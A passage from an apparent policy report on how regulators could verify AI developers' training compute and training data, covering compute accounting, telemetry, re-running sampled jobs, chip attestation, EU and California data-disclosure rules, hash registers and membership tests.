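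Rahman's most specific proposal is to require owners to register any site with more than 1,280 GB of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed is below the limit. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below a speed limit and still hold a large model. Rahman estimates that the memory rule would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP model by about 50% and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Such training would still be possible, but more sites would mean more purchases to trace and more people who could reveal it.

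### What is known about DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's case shows how hard it is to settle a dispute over compute without access to the developer's records. The company said training its R1 model cost $294,000 and mainly used H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, according to CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026). The $294,000 covers only the work of turning an existing model into R1.

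DeepSeek gave a cost of less than $6 million for V3 and, according to Rahman, also reported using 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The two figures are consistent. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so at 35% utilisation the run would take about 2.6 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. But both figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't show that either is true.

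In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, but declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official may have had good intelligence that he or she couldn't share, but nobody outside the government could check the claim.

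On 12 November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* added technical evidence from the weights, or adjustable values, of models that Chinese companies had published. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. Their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of it can survive training. The researchers found that the traces in DeepSeek's V4 models matched Blackwell chips, and they reproduced the match for V4-Flash on real Blackwells. They also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

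This fingerprint is much stronger evidence than an anonymous statement, because other researchers can repeat the analysis. But it identifies the chips that created the starting values, and a developer could in principle create those values on one type of chip and train on another. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" that the models were also trained on Blackwells, but Financial Express reported that the study had found the models "were trained using" them.

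The study also estimated that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. The estimate is based on the model's size and the training data it would need, so it does not confirm that anyone had that many chips in one place. A regulator could use it to decide how large a site to look for, but would still need shipping records or an inspection to find the chips, and the contracts to learn who supplied them and whether the supplier knew who was using them.

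## Checking what the chips were used for

Shipping records and an electricity meter can show that a building holds 10,000 busy chips, but not how much of their work was training. An official who doubts a developer's training figure has to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Compute accounting means showing that the declared uses of a set of chips add up to the total computation the chips could have done.

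Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification of chip use into separate checks. First, an inspector has to confirm that the declared uses are accurate, so that each model and output really came from the work the company describes. Second, those uses have to account for the capacity of every known data centre without leaving a large amount unexplained. Third, nobody should have a hidden site, which can be checked with satellite images, power records and chip registers.

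Baker and colleagues considered treaties under which governments check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can demand documents and fine companies. But a provider that helps its customer lie resembles a state that cheats on a treaty, because in both cases whoever runs the machines also produces the evidence. The study is a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed.

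### A balance that falls short

Suppose a provider rents a developer 10,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips could work for 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. The two companies declare the following:

| Declared use | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 5.0 million | 23% |
| Serving customers | 11.0 million | 51% |
| Idle or under repair | 2.6 million | 12% |
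| Unexplained | 3.0 million | 14% |

At 50% utilisation, the declared training comes to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer does not have to notify the European Commission. If the missing 3 million hours went into the same model, the total would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

The official finds this gap by comparing the two companies' joint account with the capacity of the hardware. Comparing their records with each other would not reveal it if both left out the same hours. A game-theoretic study that RAND published in June 2025 found that FLOP thresholds alone leave gaps in detection. In this example the declared figure is below the threshold, so nobody would have a reason to investigate based on the threshold alone.

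The companies could remove the residual by adding 3 million hours to another line of the declared balance. If they called those hours idle, an official might detect it from the electricity meter. A busy H100 accounts for about 1.4 kW, so 3 million busy hours use 4,200 MWh. Even if an idle chip drew a third as much, the site would have used 2,800 MWh more than the declared balance implied, or about a tenth of its electricity. An official could notice that difference at a site with one customer, but probably not at a site with twenty.

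Training is harder to detect when it is reported as serving customers, because the chips would have been busy either way. The accounting of chip hours is therefore only as reliable as the checks on each entry, and those checks differ mainly in whom the official has to trust.

### Trusting the provider's measurements

A data centre's own systems constantly record telemetry, such as each chip's load, power draw and network traffic. Workload classification uses these measurements to infer whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. Chips that train a large model together tend to stay busy for weeks and exchange updates at regular intervals. The load on chips that serve customers rises and falls with their users' waking hours, and each group of these chips can work largely independently of the others.

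Conventional training is the easiest kind to distinguish from serving customers. Reinforcement learning looks more like serving customers because the model spends much of its time generating text. Classifiers also make more mistakes when someone deliberately disguises one kind of work as another.

Seferis and Fist rely on measurements like these, which work well against a developer that misleads its provider. But a provider that is helping with the concealment can edit the logs before anyone classifies them, and even a perfect classifier would then give the wrong result.

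Detailed telemetry is still harder to falsify than an invoice. If each of the 10,000 chips recorded its load once a minute, the provider would have about 1.3 billion readings after 90 days, and false readings would have to match the electricity meter. But a program could generate them, so the quantity alone isn't much protection.

A regulator could also require the provider to send it a hash of the logs every night. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The provider could keep the logs until the regulator asked for them. If a developer realised it had crossed the threshold and only then asked its provider to alter earlier logs, the regulator could detect the change by checking the logs against the hashes. This wouldn't help if the two had agreed to falsify the logs from the first day.

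### Re-running a sample of the work

An official can repeat some of the work instead of relying on logs. For each declared job, the developer would save the code, the data and the model's starting state, and immediately send the regulator a hash of them. The official would later pick jobs at random, repeat a short stretch of each on a trusted computer, and compare the results with what the developer declared.

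A small sample goes a long way. If a fraction f of the declared jobs is false and the official repeats k of them, the chance of picking at least one false job is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the companies invent jobs to inflate the time they report for serving customers from 11 million to 14 million chip-hours. About 21% of the reported hours would be false, and a random sample of ten would include at least one false hour 91% of the time. If only 1% were false, the official would need to sample about 300 hours for a 95% chance of including a false one. Even if repeating each hour's work took ten hours on the official's equipment, the check would use 3,000 chip-hours, compared with the 21.6 million in the balance.

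The calculation assumes that a false job always fails the test, which is optimistic. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. An honest job can also fail to match exactly, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Developers can make their software produce exactly the same results each time, though this usually makes it slower. Otherwise the official has to accept small differences.

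A company could also list one real job twice, and both entries would pass. The official could find exact copies by comparing the saved files, but a company might have honestly run the same calculation twice, such as after a hardware failure.

Re-running also confirms what work the chips did more reliably than how long it took. Suppose the developer served customers 25 trillion tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that is 5 × 10^24 operations. The chips would have averaged about 13% of their peak speed if this took 11 million chip-hours, and 10% if it took 14 million. Both speeds are believable for this kind of work, so the companies could declare only real jobs but exaggerate the time each one took, and every sample would still match.

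Timing the re-run would help, because the logs would look inflated if work logged as one hour consistently took 47 minutes on the same kind of chip. The developer could reply, often correctly, that live traffic arrives unevenly and leaves chips waiting. Baker and colleagues treat predicting the best utilisation a given job could achieve as an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, an official will struggle to settle a disagreement over a gap this size.

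The regulator also has to decide who controls the computer that repeats the work. The developer could fake the result if it controls the computer, but if the regulator does, the developer has to hand over its code and perhaps its model. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can inspect and physically secure.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make this unnecessary. They let a developer prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. They take so much computing that a developer could only produce them for a tiny sample. If a proof took a million times as much computing as the work itself, a developer that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove one token in a billion. For 25 trillion tokens, that would be 25,000 proofs, which is plenty for a random check.

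### Signed records from the chips

Some AI chips can already sign a record of the software they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer puts in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the record. A fuller record would cover what the chip did throughout a job. Baker and colleagues expect that such records could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

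Current chip security features mostly protect a customer from outsiders or from a curious cloud company. A regulator would need protection from the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to tamper with it. The regulator would also need to determine from a record of the code whether it was training a model, even if the developer had deliberately made the code confusing. Baker and colleagues describe the security challenges as severe and warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

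If the chips sign the records of their use, the regulator has to trust only the chip maker, not the provider. This is a real improvement when the provider rents out Nvidia chips, since Nvidia isn't usually a party to the deal, but a smaller one when the provider designed the chips itself. Tom's Hardware counted roughly $800 billion of compute deals in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. By its figures, about two-thirds of that is for Google's chips or for capacity from Amazon, which also designs its own. A signature from one of those chips would depend on a key installed by engineers at one of Anthropic's investors. The regulator could ask an outside laboratory to supervise the installation.

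### Devices the verifier controls

A regulator that trusts neither the provider nor the chip maker could install its own equipment. Baker and colleagues discuss two kinds. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that an analyst can compare it with the declared work. An analog sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the power going into a rack of servers, to estimate how much computing the rack did.

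A tap can help distinguish training from serving because they move very different amounts of data. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each adjustment takes one byte, one full update is 100 GB. A customer's question and answer might be 2 kB of text, 50 million times less. Small experiments have cut the communication needed for training about 500-fold, but that would still leave the equivalent of 200 MB per update. The tap would have to sit between racks, because chips within a rack also exchange a lot of data when serving a large model. A service that generates video would need different limits from one that generates text.

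Power sensors are simpler and reveal less. They would detect busy chips that had been declared idle, and a sensor on each rack would solve the problem of the site with twenty customers. They would be much worse at distinguishing training from serving if both kept the chips equally busy.

The provider still has to let the regulator in, and it could route cables around the tap or hide some racks. The devices therefore need tamper-proof enclosures, and someone needs to visit occasionally to count the racks. The companies also need assurance that the tap won't leak their most valuable data, so both sides would have to examine the design.

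### What a regulator could use today

| Method | Whom the regulator has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider telemetry and workload classification | The compute provider | Usable now against a developer acting alone |
| Re-running a random sample | Whoever controls the computer that repeats the work | Partly ready; needs secure clusters and better tests for faked code and data |
| Signed chip records | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering | Basic features are common; full activity records need more research and perhaps new chips |
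| Network taps | The makers and installers of the tap | In development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other analog sensors | The makers and installers of the sensor | In development; some could be added to existing sites |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Employees | Usable now, with uncertain effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues conclude that companies or states could probably get around the chip-based methods and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author claims no expertise, says the tools still weren't ready to deploy in December 2026. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify today or in the near future.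 This optimism is easier to justify for the amount, which an official can estimate from power and chip numbers, than for the allocation.

Many researchers are now working on the easier problem of inference-only verification, in which inspectors confirm that chips only run approved models and any training is a violation. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes that checking whether training stays within a FLOP limit is arguably more demanding. Existing compute thresholds need this harder kind of check because they allow training, so inspectors must determine how much took place. But a regulator enforcing a reporting duty needs only enough evidence to justify inspecting company records, not the near certainty that rival governments would want from each other.

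Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They describe these as largely independent, and think that each one, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Independence matters because three methods that each missed half of all violations would together miss 12.5% if they failed independently, but 50% if they always failed in the same cases.

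If a provider is helping its customer hide training, the methods would probably fail together quite often, because the provider could falsify telemetry, obstruct a tap and choose which staff the official interviews. The electricity meter and a randomly timed visit depend less on the provider's cooperation, so they add more than another set of the provider's logs would.

### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

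Two proposals from November 2026 would have AI companies routinely publish how they use their compute. One of them, Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they devote to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which thinks AI companies should slow down as soon as possible.

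Lifland argues that a company can evade almost any restriction on AI development by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. For example, a rule that requires approval before large training runs works only to the extent that the regulator can rule out unapproved ones. Auditors would have to confirm that the company uses the compute they can see according to its declared allocation, and that it has no other compute. These two checks closely match the ones that Baker and colleagues describe. Lifland gives the piece a confidence level of "medium".

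The argument applies equally to a compute threshold, and it shows a weakness in a purely domestic audit. Lifland points out that a company could do research using models that other companies run. Those companies would record the work in their accounts as serving a customer. The same is true of synthetic training data that a developer buys, so an auditor would need records of the developer's purchases as well as its logs.

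Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how such disclosures could be made in four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Research jobs also list their code and datasets, and link to whatever started them and whatever they started in turn.
2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, estimates idle time, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort jobs by whether they could make its models more capable.
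3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Who should choose and pay that auditor is a question about penalties and incentives more than about chips.

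The links between jobs are the most useful part of the logs for detecting concealment. A training run usually follows smaller experiments and leads to tests of the finished model. If the logs contained the experiments and the tests but no run between them, an auditor would know to ask about the missing run. To remove a run convincingly, a company would have to remove or relabel everything connected to it.

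The logs would not contain transcripts for customers who have asked the company not to keep their data. This protects customers, but an auditor then can't read that traffic to confirm that it is genuine. The auditor could instead compare the traffic with what those customers paid, and should be wary if it used a large share of the chips but brought in very little money.

Dean and Larsen judge the basic version of these steps insufficient for verifying a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat during one. Executives could lie, or employees could conspire without their executives' knowledge. Dean and Larsen worry especially that companies would use outside compute or misclassify research as harmless, and they would make companies state explicitly that they are doing neither. That would help a prosecutor, because a developer that had left a supplier out of its accounts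 would have made a false statement instead of merely using a vague definition.

Dean and Larsen claim that, with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. This is an estimate, so it should carry less weight than an error rate measured in real audits. A pilot in which one team hid work and another tried to find it would provide much better evidence.

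Even if the 6% figure is right, its usefulness depends on the size of the company. Suppose it means 6% of all the compute a company uses. In the 10,000-chip example, that is 1.3 million chip-hours, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. But at $4 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation, 6% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 would buy about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 24 times the EU's threshold and more than twice California's. An audit this accurate could show whether a large company had broadly slowed its research, but it couldn't rule out an unreported model.

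### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published part of such an account. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed compute allocation as one of three measures the company wants the public to be able to follow. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

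The 6% is close to the share in an example disclosure from Dean and Larsen, where 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research, which is 5.9% of the two combined. In that example, an auditor's error of 6% of total compute would be larger than the 4% spent on other research, so the company could report twice the true amount and the auditor might not notice.

Anthropic chose a single week and did the classification itself. A regulator should choose the week, ideally after it has ended, so that the company can't arrange its work to look good. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standard methods, and that it considers compute an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on people. A percentage of research compute also doesn't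 show how many FLOP went into any one model, which is a bigger omission for a compute threshold.

A regulator can roughly check the company's reported allocation against its financial accounts. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If a developer with similar accounts reported that 65% of its chip-hours had gone to customers, as in the inflated version of the balance, the regulator would have good reason to ask why. The share of spending needn't exactly match the share of chip-hours, because a company may pay more per hour for some chips than for others. Anthropic also runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so an outsider can't reproduce the calculation.

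Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators could see whether the classification was fair. They would learn less about compute that never entered Anthropic's systems, and would need the suppliers' records to check it.

### Protecting trade secrets

The more reliable methods also reveal more of a developer's confidential information. A total of chip-hours reveals little, but a log that names every dataset and experiment would be extremely valuable to a rival, and a re-run may require access to the model itself. A developer with nothing to hide from the regulator could still reasonably fear a leak.

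Much current research tries to reduce this conflict. In May 2026, the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's models or infrastructure. Topics included re-running work, zero-knowledge proofs and analog sensors.

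A regulator could start before all of this is in place by checking chip-hours, hashes and electricity meter readings, which reveal almost nothing about how a model works. It would ask to re-run some jobs only if these checks left a lot of computing unexplained. The re-runs would happen on an isolated computer at the developer's site, and the regulator would take away only the result of the comparison. Most companies would never reach that stage, but the regulator should still re-run a few jobs at companies whose accounts balance, because a developer and supplier hiding computing together would make sure their accounts balanced.

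### Limiting the regulator's power

Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power and hold back innovation. An agency that knew what every large cluster was used for could favour one company over another, or help a government control a technology that its opponents also use. They propose limiting monitoring to large-scale compute, which would exempt most researchers and businesses.

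Baker and colleagues are particularly cautious about tools that can enforce a rule as well as check it. A chip that reports its activity might also shut down on command, and whoever could give that command would have great power over the industry. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For a reporting duty, it would be simpler to leave out the shutdown function, since fines and court orders are already available for enforcement.

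In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they recommend speeding up work on verification technology. This suggests that people can support better measurement without agreeing on what to restrict.

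Officials' discretion also depends on what they measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that rules based on judgements of risk are more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because those judgements are subjective. Limits on compute allocation leave less room for abuse or incompetence, but don't remove it. Dean and Larsen admit that research on capabilities is hard to define, and an official could use a borderline case to punish a company the government disliked. Whether chips were training a model is a narrower question. A regulator that only enforces a compute threshold should therefore ask for chip-hours by type of work, and doesn't need to judge which research projects are worthwhile.

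## Checking what data was used and who supplied it

A regulator can establish how many chip-hours went into a model without learning what data the model was trained on. The training text might include pirated books, hospital records or the answers to a test that officials plan to run on the finished model. The developer and its data vendors can hide such material more easily than computing time.

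### Why data is harder to count than compute

Training data is harder to detect physically than the chips that process it. Ten thousand H100s fill a large room and their power use shows up on an electricity meter, while ten trillion tokens of plain English text take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A vendor can also send a copy over the internet and keep the original, so checking its stock would not reveal the sale. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data nonrivalrous, meaning that one company's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else.

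They also find no agreed unit for measuring data. AI researchers measure it in tokens, economists in datasets, and regulators in individual records. A hospital archive could be one dataset, 50,000 records or 200 million tokens. If the hospital reported records and the developer reported tokens, both reports could be true, but an official couldn't tell whether they described the same purchase.

An invoice is less useful for checking data than for checking chips, because prices vary so much between types of data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list books licensed at $5,000 a title and video at $1 to $4 a minute. At those prices, $1 million could buy 200 books or at least 250,000 minutes of video. Sellers may also take part of their payment in kind. News Corp, for example, receives both cash and credits to spend on OpenAI's models, so a bank transfer would show only part of the price.

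After a supplier delivers data, the developer usually removes duplicates and mixes the data with text from other sources, and may have a model reword some of it. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, explain that details such as the licence and the method of collection often get lost as data is copied. They cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% left out licence information and more than half of the licences listed were wrong. Many false statements about where data came from will therefore be honest mistakes, so an official who finds one needs to ask what the developer knew.

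### What developers have to disclose

The EU requires developers to report training compute only for the largest models, but its rules on disclosing training data apply much more broadly. The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* states that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on sale when the duty began.

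Developers have to use the Commission's six-page template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts. The first identifies the developer and the model. The second covers data sources, with separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

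Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the template for giving the size of each dataset in broad ranges. The group had proposed exact figures. Ranges are probably enough to tell a publisher what kind of text a developer used, but too vague for checking one company's records against another's. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the Commission's AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't investigate whether particular works were used.

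California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets on their websites. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the summary must cover, including the data's sources, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law provides no standard form and names no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general would probably have to sue under a general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is half the price of one book in the deal above, although the total would depend on how a court counted violations.

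Both laws put the duty on the developer. Neither requires the vendor to file a matching report, so an official has nothing to compare the developer's summary with.

### From five summaries to eighty

When Blankvoort and colleagues searched for EU training-data summaries in January 2026, they found only five. They assessed each on 242 points, such as whether the developer had named its public datasets. Four passed and one, for Microsoft's Phi, failed. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Apertus, a model from a Swiss research initiative, scored highest, so it is hard to argue that the form is too much work for a large company.

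The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a much higher count. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that includes Blankvoort and Pandit, found that most summaries gave too little detail to act on. Many listed Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without naming the version, so nobody could look up which pages the model was trained on. The template has a field for the websites a developer scraped, but no developer had listed any.

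The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these companies had not published the form or had not answered informal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the AI Office is using the requests to demand the missing summaries. A company that keeps ignoring the requests risks a fine, and one that breaks the Act itself can be fined up to 3% of its annual turnover.

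By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance that the lab had not found in August. The timing suggests that enforcement made a difference, though developers also released many new models in those months. The lab thinks another 46 models need a summary but don't have one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It calls this count preliminary, and some developers may believe a summary for one model also covers closely related models.

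| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

These grades mostly measure how clear and complete each document is. The reviewers had no access to the training data of companies such as OpenAI or Google, so a well-written summary that left out an embarrassing dataset could have scored highly.

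The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reviewed ten large developers and found similarly vague statements, such as "training data may incidentally include personal data", according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). All ten have made or promised improvements. The review relied partly on what the developers told the regulator, so it was better suited to finding poor explanations than hidden data.

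### Three ways disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues argue that data disclosure laws tend to rest on three mistaken assumptions. The laws may not require the information needed to meet their stated goals. They may require it without anyone checking whether it is true. And even accurate disclosures may not change how developers behave.

Copyright is an example of the first problem. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her book gains little from reading that the training data includes "books". She needs a yes or no answer about that one title. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and say that no current policy requires it.

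The second problem matters most for joint concealment, and Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Food inspectors could at least have a product analysed in a laboratory, whereas Shen and colleagues call it "extremely challenging" to verify a data summary from the finished model alone.

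They also point out that a developer that lists a pirated dataset gives the copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, while one that says nothing risks only the smaller penalty for poor disclosure. Under AB 2013, a rational developer might therefore say nothing. The EU's larger fines make silence less attractive, but only if the Commission can detect the omission.

A list of training data may include data that the developer never used, or omit data that it did use. Someone hiding a dataset would omit it, and omissions are much harder to detect because the official checking the list doesn't know which documents to test for.

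### Deals that are only partly visible

Few data deals are public in any detail. Jia and colleagues collected 73 that had been disclosed in some form. The price was undisclosed in 57 of them, and the buyer was unnamed in eight. Such details are usually withheld for ordinary commercial confidentiality, but when the buyer is unnamed, a regulator with no power to question the seller would have to guess whose summary should include the data.

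A dispute with an unwilling supplier is more likely to become public. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped users' comments without permission to train Claude. Reddit had no agreement with Anthropic to protect, and it had a strong reason to complain because it sells access to its users' posts, including to Google for about $60 million a year. AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped websites in Anthropic's summary. That omission doesn't show that Reddit's allegation is true, since other developers left the same field blank.

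When a supplier shares data willingly, the people with reason to complain may not know about it. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, shared patients' data with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. In 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that patients had not been adequately informed, as data protection law required. A similar transfer of non-personal data, such as source code or exam questions, would have fallen outside that law and might never have reached a regulator.

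### Registering the data before training

An official could have a developer commit to a list of its training files before the run begins. The developer would calculate a hash, the short code described earlier, for every file. It would then combine the hashes in pairs and keep pairing the results until a single code remained. The developer would send that code to the regulator, which would record the date.

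The regulator would learn nothing about the data at this stage. If it later asked about a particular file, the developer could prove the file was on the list by providing a few of the intermediate codes, about 30 for a list of a billion files. If the hashes were in numerical order, the developer could also prove a file was not on the list by showing the two neighbouring entries it would have come between. This would give an author her yes or no answer without exposing the other files.

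Comparing hashes would identify only exact copies, because changing a single comma changes the hash. A register can detect lightly edited copies if it also stores fingerprints of short overlapping passages. For example, a 1,000-word article contains 991 runs of ten consecutive words. Replacing one word in the middle changes ten of them, so 981, or 99%, still match. If a model rewrote the whole article, there might be no matches. The register should therefore include the original files as well as the processed text, and record which files each synthetic dataset was based on.

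A dated register stops a developer from quietly removing a dataset from it after someone complains. But the developer can still leave the dataset out at the start, so the regulator also needs a record that the developer doesn't control.

### Registering sales

For each delivery, the vendor could log the buyer and its ultimate owner, the date, the number of tokens or records, the source, the licence and the file hashes. The regulator could then look for the same hashes in the developer's register. Hashes don't depend on price or units, so comparing them avoids most of the measurement problems. A missing hash wouldn't prove that the developer hid something, because it might have had a good reason not to train on everything it bought.

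Shen and colleagues list vendor names and contract text among the things a law could make developers disclose. They cite no existing law that requires either. They also expect complaints will often have to come from consumers, data workers or vendors who know a disclosure is wrong. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. A sales register would let officials check those complaints against a record of what was sold.

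California already has a registry of data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. Shen and colleagues note that the state's privacy agency has taken action against brokers that failed to register or pay the annual fee. Officials can at least use such a registry to find out which companies to ask. But many AI data vendors sell books, video or answers written by experts, and may not count as brokers.

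Vendors would probably file better information if the register were confidential. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a voluntary, often published form for companies that sell AI products to American local governments. They interviewed 19 people and examined 39 completed forms. Many sellers treated the form as marketing, and they limited what they revealed because they worried about lawsuits and competitors. The coalition that runs the scheme mostly checks forms for completeness, not accuracy. The study is small and concerns a different kind of vendor, but the same worries would apply to a company asked to publish its customer list.

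A sales register fails if the vendor omits the sale, and a small vendor may have few employees who could reveal the omission. The official then has to look for signs of the data in the model itself.

### Testing a model for particular documents

A membership test estimates whether a document was in a model's training data. The tester usually measures how well the model predicts each word of the document, because models tend to be a little better at predicting text they have trained on. If the score passes a cut-off, the test flags the document as likely training data.

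Suppose a test flags 5% of the documents that a developer used and 1% of those it didn't use. A flag on one document is weak evidence that the developer used it. If an official thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of this, the flag would raise that to only 36%.

The test is far more informative for a large collection. If a vendor's archive holds 10,000 documents, the test should flag about 500 if the developer used them all and about 100 if it used none. If the documents are independent, the lower figure would seldom vary by more than 20 by chance. A result of 300 would suggest that the developer used roughly half the archive. With only 100 documents, the expected counts are five and one. An official who treated four or more flags as a positive result would miss about a quarter of the developers that had used the documents and wrongly suspect about 2% of those that hadn't.

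All of this depends on the 1% rate of false flags being right for the archive's documents. The tester has to measure that rate on a control set, documents that the developer definitely didn't use. Suppose the archive consists of famous novels and the control set of obscure ones. The internet is full of quotations from famous novels, so a model might predict them well even if the developer never had the books. If the true rate of false flags for such novels were 5%, the test would flag 500 of them whether or not the developer had bought the archive. A control set of newer documents causes a similar problem, because a model is worse at predicting text about events after its training ended.

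When testing whether a model was trained on particular documents, the best controls are documents of the same kind and date that nobody could have obtained. A vendor could create them by randomly withholding one document in ten from every sale. But a vendor helping with the concealment could secretly deliver the withheld documents too, and the test would then flag sold and withheld documents equally often. The author or the regulator, rather than the vendor, should therefore choose and keep the control documents.

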